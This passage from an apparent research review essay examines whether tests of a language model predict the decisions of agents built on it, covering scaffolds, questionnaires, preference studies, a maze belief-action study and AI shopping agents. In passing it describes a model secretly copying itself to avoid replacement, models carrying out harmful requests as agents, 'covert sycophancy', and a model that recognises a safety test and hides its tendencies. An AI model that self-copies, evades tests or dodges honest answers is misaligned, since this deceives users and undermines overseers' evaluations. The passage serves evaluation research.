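Engineers also design scaffolds to raise task success, so they tend to drop scaffolds that lower it. They rarely select a scaffold for its effect on sycophancy, so it may raise or lower sycophancy. Scaffolds can still affect bias, since the critic and map-reduce both changed some bias scores considerably. The two bodies of evidence are hard to compare directly because they use different tasks, scaffolds and measures.

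### Components that interfere with one another

Adding more components to a scaffold can also make an agent worse. In Liu's experiment with five components, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five, over ten runs on questions that require combining facts from several articles. The score measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer. Liu reran ten combinations that added one or more components to tools, and all ten averaged lower than tools alone, although four of the differences could easily be due to chance.

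The best combination of components depended on the task. On school mathematics, the same model was right 43% of the time with tools, structured reasoning and reflection, 24% with all five components, and 22% with tools alone. In the published scores, adding reflection to tools raised accuracy from 22% to 33%, which contradicts Liu's claim that adding any one component to tools made accuracy worse. Liu uses that claim to argue that a designer who added one component at a time would never find the best combination.

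Another of Liu's examples shows how easily a single run can mislead. Adding structured reasoning to tools lowered the score on the factual questions, but adding it to tools, planning and reflection raised the score from 0.160 to 0.254. Most of that gain was probably luck, because the combination of all four averaged only 0.170 over ten runs.

Interference may fade as models improve. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.396 with tools alone and 0.398 with all five components, which suggests that it could ignore unnecessary instructions. This result fits the model view, but it comes from 100 questions on one benchmark. The components were also only short instructions in the prompt, and their wording mattered. Across three paraphrases of the instructions, tools alone always scored higher than all five components together, but the rankings of the six combinations tested agreed only weakly (correlations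 of 0.14 to 0.49). A full description of a configuration therefore has to include the exact prompts.

### Different scaffolds, different solved problems

Two scaffolds can have similar scores but succeed on different problems. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares five open-source scaffolds on 300 software problems, using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The best scaffold solved 147 problems, and the others solved between 102 and 119. Together the five solved 184 different problems, but only 52 were solved by all five.

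Hao and colleagues conclude that many apparent limits of a model are limits of its scaffold, but chance could produce much of the same pattern. A single agent that always solved 48 of the problems, had an even chance on each of another 140 and never solved the rest would solve 118 per run on average. Five runs of that agent would together solve about 184 problems, with about 52 solved every time, just as in the comparison of five scaffolds.

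Real agents may be less random than the imaginary agent, but Hao and colleagues don't report repeated runs of any one scaffold, so their results don't show how much less. The imaginary agent would almost never solve 147 problems in one run, so the best scaffold's lead is probably not due to chance. The partial overlap is much weaker evidence that each scaffold gave GPT-4o different abilities.

### What counts as a scaffold

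Some studies of "scaffolds" change only the prompt. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, tested whether models treat people differently in hiring, lending and medical decisions when only the name on a profile changes. Their conditions have names that suggest increasingly elaborate agents:

- In the direct condition, the model simply decides.
- In the reasoning condition, it first thinks step by step.
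- In the "simulated panel", it plays both an advocate and a sceptical reviewer within one reply.
- In the last condition, it can ask for one more piece of information, but it never receives an answer and has to decide anyway.

Morla and colleagues state that each condition is a single call, with no tool use or multi-step process. They add that an earlier draft overstated the panel by describing it as two agents passing work to each other. Results from these conditions can show how instructions affect discrimination, but not what happens when an agent retrieves a real credit record or reads another agent's assessment. Most of the ReAct runs in *Safety Under Scaffolding* have the same limitation.

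Morla and colleagues also corrected a statistical mistake that could affect comparisons of scaffolds. In an earlier draft, they compared the gap between the highest and lowest scores of six groups with the gap between two repeated runs. The ratio was about 2.4, which they treated as substantial discrimination between the groups. But even when the groups don't differ at all, the gap between the highest and lowest of six scores is on average about 2.25 times the gap between two. By the same reasoning, the best and worst of five identical scaffolds would differ on average by about twice as much as two runs of one of them.

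### What would settle the point

Researchers could run several current models in the same scaffolds, including some that use real tools over many steps, and repeat every configuration several times. The tasks should measure both bias and success. For instance, a user could tell a purchasing agent that they favour the supplier Cedar when the delivery records show that Birch is better. The researchers would record the information passed to each model call, then repeat the runs with any missing information restored.

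If a scaffold still changed most models' decisions in the same way after this repair, that would favour the system view, because the change would come from how the system uses information. If the repair removed most of the differences and the models kept their ranking and characteristic errors, that would favour the model view. If scaffolds still pushed models in opposite directions, by more than the variation between repeated runs, each configuration would need its own test.

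## Predicting an agent's decisions from tests of its model

Asking a model questions takes much less work than running every agent that people might build on it, so it matters a great deal whether the answers predict what those agents do. Tests of the model should predict an agent's decisions well if the model is the reasoner, but miss much of the agent's behaviour if the system is. If only configurations can be assessed, forecasts should work only for configurations close to the tested one.

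### The case against questionnaires

*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that scaffold-generalization is probably false. It criticises tests that describe a situation in a few sentences, usually offer a fixed set of answers, and treat the model's answer as a sign of how it would behave. Many safety tests take this form, as do the questions about risk and framing that Bini and colleagues put to twelve models. Psychologists trust a questionnaire about extraversion only if people who score high on it also act more outgoing, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young want the same kind of evidence for models.

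They describe four differences between a model that answers such a test and an agent built on that model.

| | Model answering a questionnaire | Agent at work |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A short description that points out the important facts | Long, mixed text from emails, files and tools, from which the model has to infer those facts |
| Outputs | Usually one of a few given options | Sequences of commands that the model puts together itself |
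| Interaction | Usually a single answer | Many steps, each of which can change what the model reads next |
| Internal processing | No stored memories and often no reasoning before the answer | Prompts that ask for plans, plus memories and retrieved documents |

In one example, a model is told in a questionnaire that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it would. An agent in that situation would instead receive a fire safety policy, messages about lunch, an email that mentions the new model, and a folder of deployment files, none of which presents copying as an option. The questionnaire could therefore mislead in either direction. A model that answers "yes" might never generate that option when running as an agent, and one that answers "no" might copy itself as a step in some other task.

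They cite experiments in which models refused harmful requests in a chat but carried them out as agents. In another experiment, standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in conversations but not in agentic tasks.

Other evidence from Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young is less relevant. For example, they report that a simple scaffold raised success on an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to 74%. This is a change in ability, and they distinguish ability from tendency and say that their argument is about tendencies. A scaffold could make a model much better at puzzles without making it more or less honest.

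They also point out that small changes of wording can change a model's answers, which makes a questionnaire unreliable and therefore invalid. They doubt that averaging over many wordings would help, because the possible actions often differ in kind. This seems too pessimistic for a choice an agent makes thousands of times, such as which product to buy, because the forecast is then of how often the agent picks each option.

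A chat test can also be useful when models behave differently as agents. Suppose three models refuse 95%, 90% and 80% of harmful requests in a chat, but 60%, 50% and 30% as agents. The chat test badly overstates how safe the agents are, but it ranks them correctly, and someone who knew the usual size of the drop could correct for much of it. To show that a questionnaire has no predictive value, researchers would have to find that models' answers are unrelated to their behaviour as agents.

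Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and say that whether scaffold-generalization holds is an open empirical question. They consider two reasons it might hold. A description of a situation might put a model in the same internal state as the situation itself would, or the model might correctly predict its own behaviour and report it honestly. They doubt the first because models can increasingly tell tests from real use, and the second because it requires both self-knowledge and honesty.

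The best reply to them is narrower. A tendency seen in a test should carry over wherever a call inside the agent resembles a call in the test. For example, agents also give their models lists to read, so a model that favours the first item in a list should do so there too, even if it doesn't mistake the test for reality.

### One bias and three forecasts

Even if a tendency carries over to every call, it doesn't settle what the agent will decide. Suppose a model compares two equally good products and picks the one listed first 60% of the time. An agent that makes one call will do the same. If the scaffold instead takes five independent votes on the same listing, the first product wins whenever it gets at least three votes, which happens with probability:

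10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

If the scaffold reshuffles the two products before each vote, each product comes first half the time, so each vote is equally likely to go to either. The product originally listed first then wins 50% of the time. The same bias therefore leads to forecasts of 60%, 68% and 50%, depending on the scaffold.

A more cautious scaffold might call the model once in each order and buy only if both calls return the same product. For each product, the probability that both calls return it would be 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the two calls would return different products 52% of the time. If the scaffold passes those cases to a person, the bias no longer affects which product the agent buys, but the person has to decide about half the purchases.

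When one product is better, the order can matter more. Suppose the model picks the better product 80% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. If the shop lists the better product second, a majority of five votes on that listing chooses it 32% of the time. If the agent reshuffles the products before each vote, each vote goes to the better product 60% of the time, and the majority chooses it 68% of the time.

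The 68% figure for equally good products is for a model that chooses the first product 60% of the time in every category. If the model instead averages 60% by choosing it 90% of the time in half the categories and 30% in the other half, like the mixture in the earlier voting example, five votes on the same listing choose the first product only 58% of the time, while reshuffling still gives 50%.

The 60% figure also isn't enough to predict the agent's choices if the scaffold changes which product comes first. If the scaffold sorts the products from cheapest to most expensive before the model sees them, a preference for the first product becomes a preference for the cheapest one. A test of the model alone doesn't show how the scaffold will sort them.

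### How the method of asking changes the gap

Researchers often compare a model's "stated" preferences, which it expresses about values or outcomes in general, with its "revealed" preferences, which they infer from its choices in particular cases. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that the difference between the two depends heavily on how researchers question the model.

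They tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. To measure stated preferences, they asked each model to compare the values in pairs. To measure revealed preferences, they gave it 3,000 dilemmas with two possible actions each, and ranked the values by how often the model chose the action consistent with each value. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

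Mahajan and colleagues measured the correlation between how models compared values and how they chose in dilemmas. When models had to choose one side in both parts, the correlation varied widely between models. When they could answer "equal" or "depends" in the value comparisons but still had to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation for Llama 3.1 405B rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When they could also abstain in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

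The models stayed the same, so these changes came from the method. Letting the models abstain when comparing values removed weak preferences from the ranking, leaving those more likely to show in the dilemmas. But some models abstained in nearly all the dilemmas, so the few choices they did make gave a poor ranking.

The right method for forecasting an agent's decisions depends on whether the agent has to choose. The forced-choice test suits an agent that must place an order, and the version that allows abstention suits one that can ask its user instead. A single correlation between stated and revealed preferences can't describe both agents.

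Mahajan and colleagues also tried to bring each model's choices in line with its stated ranking by putting that ranking in its instructions before it faced the dilemmas. This didn't reliably work, and the choices of Claude models moved further from their rankings.

Even the "revealed" preferences in this study are answers to described scenarios. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young list the same collection of dilemmas among the questionnaires they criticise. The experiment therefore shows that answers to two kinds of questions can conflict, which is a reason to be cautious about both, but it doesn't measure how well either kind predicts an agent's decisions.

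### Choices that a model has to carry out

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring behaviour by making models do the tasks they chose. It tested 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4. In one experiment, models chose between a short version of a task and one with twice as many items. They chose the short version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting Roman numerals, than for creative tasks of similar length, such as writing metaphors. The difference tended to be larger for more capable models.

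In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They strongly avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues estimate that a model would choose such a question only about one time in seven over an otherwise similar question whose honest answer would not be unwelcome. The researchers call this "covert sycophancy", because the model avoids giving the unwelcome answer by choosing the other question.

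A test that gives a model one question at a time could miss this tendency. The model might answer every unwelcome question honestly when it has no alternative, but an agent built on it might leave awkward customer complaints until last if it can choose which to handle first.

The study also supports the reply to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young. Earlier work on stated preferences found that more capable models have stronger preferences and fewer circular ones. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in choices that models had to carry out. The three experiments measured the models' choices but not their separate statements about the same tasks, so they confirm a general pattern but don't show whether a particular model does what it says it would.

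Models' preferences were also more alike for kinds of question, where the median correlation between two models' rankings was about 0.79, than for professional work such as finance and real estate, where it was about 0.5 to 0.6. A forecast based on what most models prefer would therefore work better for an agent that answers questions than for one that chooses between jobs.

Several of the models were strongly influenced by which option came first. Wang and colleagues randomised the order, estimated the size of this effect and removed it from their results. That is the right way to study which tasks a model prefers, but a forecaster has to include the effect, because an agent's decision depends on both the preference and the order in which it sees the options.

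The setting was still simple. The model named one of two tasks on the first line of its reply and then began the work in the same reply. Such choices are informative about people because having to do a long task matters to them, and it is also unclear whether it matters to a model in the same way.

### The belief–action gap

An agent can have the right information and still act as if it didn't. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measured this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in a small grid maze. The agent had to collect a key, open a locked door and reach a goal. At each step, the model received a text picture of the whole maze, reasoned about it and moved one cell. The researchers recorded 3,194 decisions across 200 attempts.

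Small statistical models, called probes, were trained to decode the agent's position and the state of the key and door from the activity inside the language model. The decoded information was treated as the agent's belief about its situation. The agent's moves were used to estimate how much it valued being in each state. The belief–action gap is the expected value of the best move under the decoded belief minus the expected value of the move the agent made.

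Suppose the decoded belief gives a 70% chance that the agent is in a cell where it should go left and a 30% chance that it is in one where it should go right. If the better move is worth 1 and the other 0, going left is worth 0.7 on average and going right 0.3. The belief–action gap is then 0.4 if the agent goes right and zero if it goes left. Going left will still be wrong 30% of the time, because the agent doesn't know which cell it is in.

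The model's moves fitted its decoded beliefs better when it reasoned first. The average gap was 0.268 with reasoning and 0.467 when the researchers forced the model to move without it. But the probes recovered less about where the agent was after reasoning. On states that they hadn't seen in training, the probes for position were exactly right 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards.

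The size of the gap is uncertain. The estimated values predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. The researchers also estimated the values separately for the two conditions, so the two gaps may not be on quite the same scale. In addition, a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use.

More direct evidence comes from three cases in which the agent walked into a wall. When the researchers asked the model about the same maze, it correctly answered that the direction was blocked. In those cases, the model would have received full marks on a questionnaire about the maze. The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common such failures are.

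Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and forced it to choose a direction. In half of the decisions, its preferred move had stopped changing by about 49% of the way through. When the written reasoning contained a clear decision, the forced choice had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens (words or pieces of words). As in the debates that Batra and colleagues studied, the text doesn't reliably show when the model decided. But an early forced choice can predict the final move, which is encouraging for forecasting.

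### Estimating preferences and errors together

A forecast can go wrong because the analyst attributes an error in decision-making to the agent's preferences. Suppose a model and another player fish from a shared stock, and the model takes so many fish that few are left for later rounds. The model may give no weight to the other player's payoff, or it may give weight to it but plan only for the current round. If the second explanation is right, an analyst who assumes that the model plans perfectly will wrongly conclude that it is selfish and predict selfish choices in a one-round game.

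*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) uses a Preference-Behavior Model to try to separate these explanations. One part describes how much an agent cares about its own earnings, the other player's earnings, the gap between them, and the environment. The other part describes how the agent departs from the best choice given those preferences. It may look only one step ahead, give little weight to later rounds, repeat its last action, or choose imprecisely.

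Leaving out planning and repetition, the chance that an agent picks an option is:

(1 − ε) × e^(βq) / (sum of e^(βq) over all options) + ε / n

Here q is the option's value to the agent, n is the number of options, and β measures how closely choices follow the values. The lapse rate, ε, is how often the agent picks at random. If two options differ in value by 0.1, β is 20 and there are no lapses, the agent picks the better option 88% of the time. A lapse rate of 10% lowers this to 84%. The researchers estimated the preferences and the errors together by finding which combinations of the two made the observed choices likely.

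Researchers tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games of up to five rounds. In the first, players contributed to a common fund. In the second, they had to contribute enough to reduce the risk of a shared loss, and in the third, they drew on a shared resource. The researchers also gave the models 15 preference tests, most adapted from established tests for people. These tests ask for separate choices, such as how to divide money.

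In those tests, all three models gave about equal weight to their own earnings and the other player's, but in the games they gave the other player's earnings almost no weight. Predictions from the tests consistently underestimated how much the models earned for themselves, even in the last round. There was nothing left to plan for by then, so failure to look ahead can't explain the difference.

Estimates from one game were more useful for predicting choices in another. Without adjustment, they generally predicted the model's choices at least as accurately as a forecast that assumed the model played optimally given what it had been told to value. Exceptions included Qwen's choices about the shared resource. Within each game, estimating preferences and errors together also predicted choices in new scenarios better than assuming optimal play or assuming that the model had the preferences in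 its instructions.

The preference tests still had some value. When Abels and colleagues instructed the models to hold various priorities, such as caring only about money or only about the environment, estimates from the tests had a correlation of 0.83 with the instructions. Estimates from the games did slightly better, at 0.87 to 0.92. Even when the overall correlation is strong, however, models can depart far from an instruction in a particular game. Models told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.95 in the tests and 0.99 in the game about shared losses, but only 0.42 in the game about a shared resource.

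These results support a middle position. The models had tendencies that carried over between games with different rules, which fits the model view, but their answers to separate questions about their preferences predicted those tendencies poorly. However, the other player always followed a fixed rule stated in the prompt, and the researchers used only one wording for each game. The models also had no tools, so the study doesn't show whether the estimates would carry over to an agent that has to find out what the other player is doing.

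### Agents in markets

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a more practical test, an imitation online shop whose pages show eight products in two rows of four. They created 500 versions of the page for each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines. They randomised the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels, so they could measure how each affected which product was chosen.

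The table, calculated from the published estimates, shows how often three models would choose a product in various positions if all eight products were identical. If position had no effect, every figure would be 12.5%.

| Position | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, first column | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, second column | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, third column | 23% | 12% | 20% |
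| Top row, fourth column | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Bottom row, fourth column | 5% | 4% | 12% |

All three models preferred the top row to the bottom row, but they preferred different columns. When the researchers replaced the page with a plain ranked list of product data, position still affected the models' choices, but the favoured positions changed. Claude had tended to avoid the first column on the page but favoured the first item in the list, while Gemini favoured the third. So someone who tested a model in one format would correctly predict that position matters in the other, but could be wrong about which product benefits.

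Telling the models to ignore position hardly helped. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a much larger effect, changing its preference from the bottom row to the top. A model update can therefore make a forecast wrong even if the scaffold and the shop stay the same.

The models also made mistakes when one product was clearly better. When eight products were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15%. Larger differences reduced these errors.

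For a product that would otherwise sell 10% of the time, an "Overall Pick" label raised the figure to 24% with Claude, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini. A "Sponsored" label lowered it to between 8% and 9%. Following a recommendation can be rational, since a shop may know something about quality that the page doesn't show. The effect of position is harder to justify because the researchers assigned positions at random, although in a real shop a high position might also indicate quality.

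Sellers can exploit such tendencies. When another model rewrote one product's description to appeal to the buyer, the product's share of sales rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the buying model. Three quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, but the most successful one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points. A fixed test of the buying model would not measure this effect, because no seller in the test adapts its descriptions to the model.

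The systems that Allouah and colleagues describe as agents involve little more than a single model call. A program opens the page, takes a screenshot and prompts the model to choose. The model has no product pages to open or sellers to question. The experiment is good evidence that a bias carries over between two ways of presenting a list, but much weaker evidence about agents that search over many steps.

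Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) went further in *Magentic Marketplace*, which describes a simulated market built mostly at Microsoft. Customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive proposals and pay. A customer might want a restaurant that serves particular dishes and has free parking, and the customer's agent doesn't know at the start which business can provide this or at what price.

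The best models came close to the best possible outcome for customers, but only when search worked ideally, and results got much worse as the market grew. Every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, so replying quickly helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as offering better quality.

The preference for early proposals may be a bias towards the first item in a list, since the earliest proposal may also come first in the text that the model reads. But an agent might also accept the first reasonable offer without waiting for others. A questionnaire that presents all the offers together can detect only the list bias. Shuffling the proposals would help against that bias, but not if the agent pays before the other proposals arrive.

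The position bias in these markets was already known from single calls, such as tests in which a model judges two replies. The premium for fast replies and the decline in larger markets arise from how agents search and negotiate, and have no counterpart in the single-call tests described earlier. Both market studies used models from 2025 or earlier. Xiao and Yu found that the order of search results still affected most of the newer models they tested, so at least the order effect isn't limited to older models.

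### A procedure for forecasting

These findings suggest a way to use tests of a model without assuming that its answers carry over directly to the agent. Suppose a firm wants to know how often its purchasing agent, which takes five votes on each listing, will choose the first of two equally good products.

1. Run the agent a few times and save the exact prompts in which the model makes its choice. These replace the tidy descriptions of a questionnaire.
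2. Call the model many times on each of a few hundred such listings, in both orders, and record how often it picks each product. Keep the results for each listing separate, because an average hides the differences between them.
3. Measure how strongly the calls' choices are correlated, and check whether any call reads another's answer.
4. Apply the scaffold's own rule for combining answers to these results and write down the forecast. If the rule is complicated, a program can simulate it.
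5. Run the complete agent on new listings and compare its choices with the forecast.

In the product example, the forecast is 68% if the votes are independent with the same tendency on every listing, 58% in the mixed case and 50% with reshuffling. A trial on 400 new listings has a standard error of about 2.5 points, small enough to tell these forecasts apart.

A wrong forecast is also informative. If the firm predicts 68% and the agent picks the first product 80% of the time, the bias may be stronger in the full agent than in the test. The agent would reach 80% if each call favored the first product 67.5% of the time. If the agent picks it only 60% of the time, the five votes may nearly always agree, perhaps because later calls receive the earlier answers as input.

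The firm needs to test the full agent even when the first four steps seem to work, because a scaffold may drop some of the answer options, as map-reduce did, or affect two models in opposite ways. The firm should also repeat the procedure after any change to the model, the prompts or the format of the listings, as the update to Gemini shows.

The procedure works best for short, frequent decisions. In a long task, each choice affects what the model reads next, so the firm would need to measure the model's choices at many stages, including stages that follow a mistake. With enough stages, testing the model costs the firm more than running the agent.

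Rare and dangerous actions are even harder to predict. If an agent does something harmful once in 10,000 runs, a trial of 400 runs has about a 96% chance of missing it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest checking a safety test on models trained to have a known bad tendency. If the test can't identify those models across a range of scaffolds and situations, a good score on it is only weak evidence of safety. If it can, that provides some support for the test, though a model that recognises the test and hides its tendency could still pass.

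### What would settle the point

Researchers could hold a competition to forecast agents' decisions. They would give several current models questionnaires and repeated single-call choices, then publish forecasts before running the same models in a range of scaffolds with real tools. One set of forecasts would use only the questionnaire answers. Another would combine the distribution of single-call choices with each scaffold's rules, and a third would use the same model's behavior in other scaffolds. The tasks should include purchases, negotiations and opportunities to mislead a user.

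If forecasts from the model's own choices were accurate in most scaffolds, that would favour the model view. It would show that the model's tendencies are stable across scaffolds, although a defender of the system view could reply that the forecasts also need the scaffold's rules. If the forecasts were wrong in the same direction for most models, because agents regularly did things that no single call to the model revealed, that would favour the system view. If the errors varied with the combination of model and scaffold, and only results from very similar configurations were useful, each configuration would need its own test.
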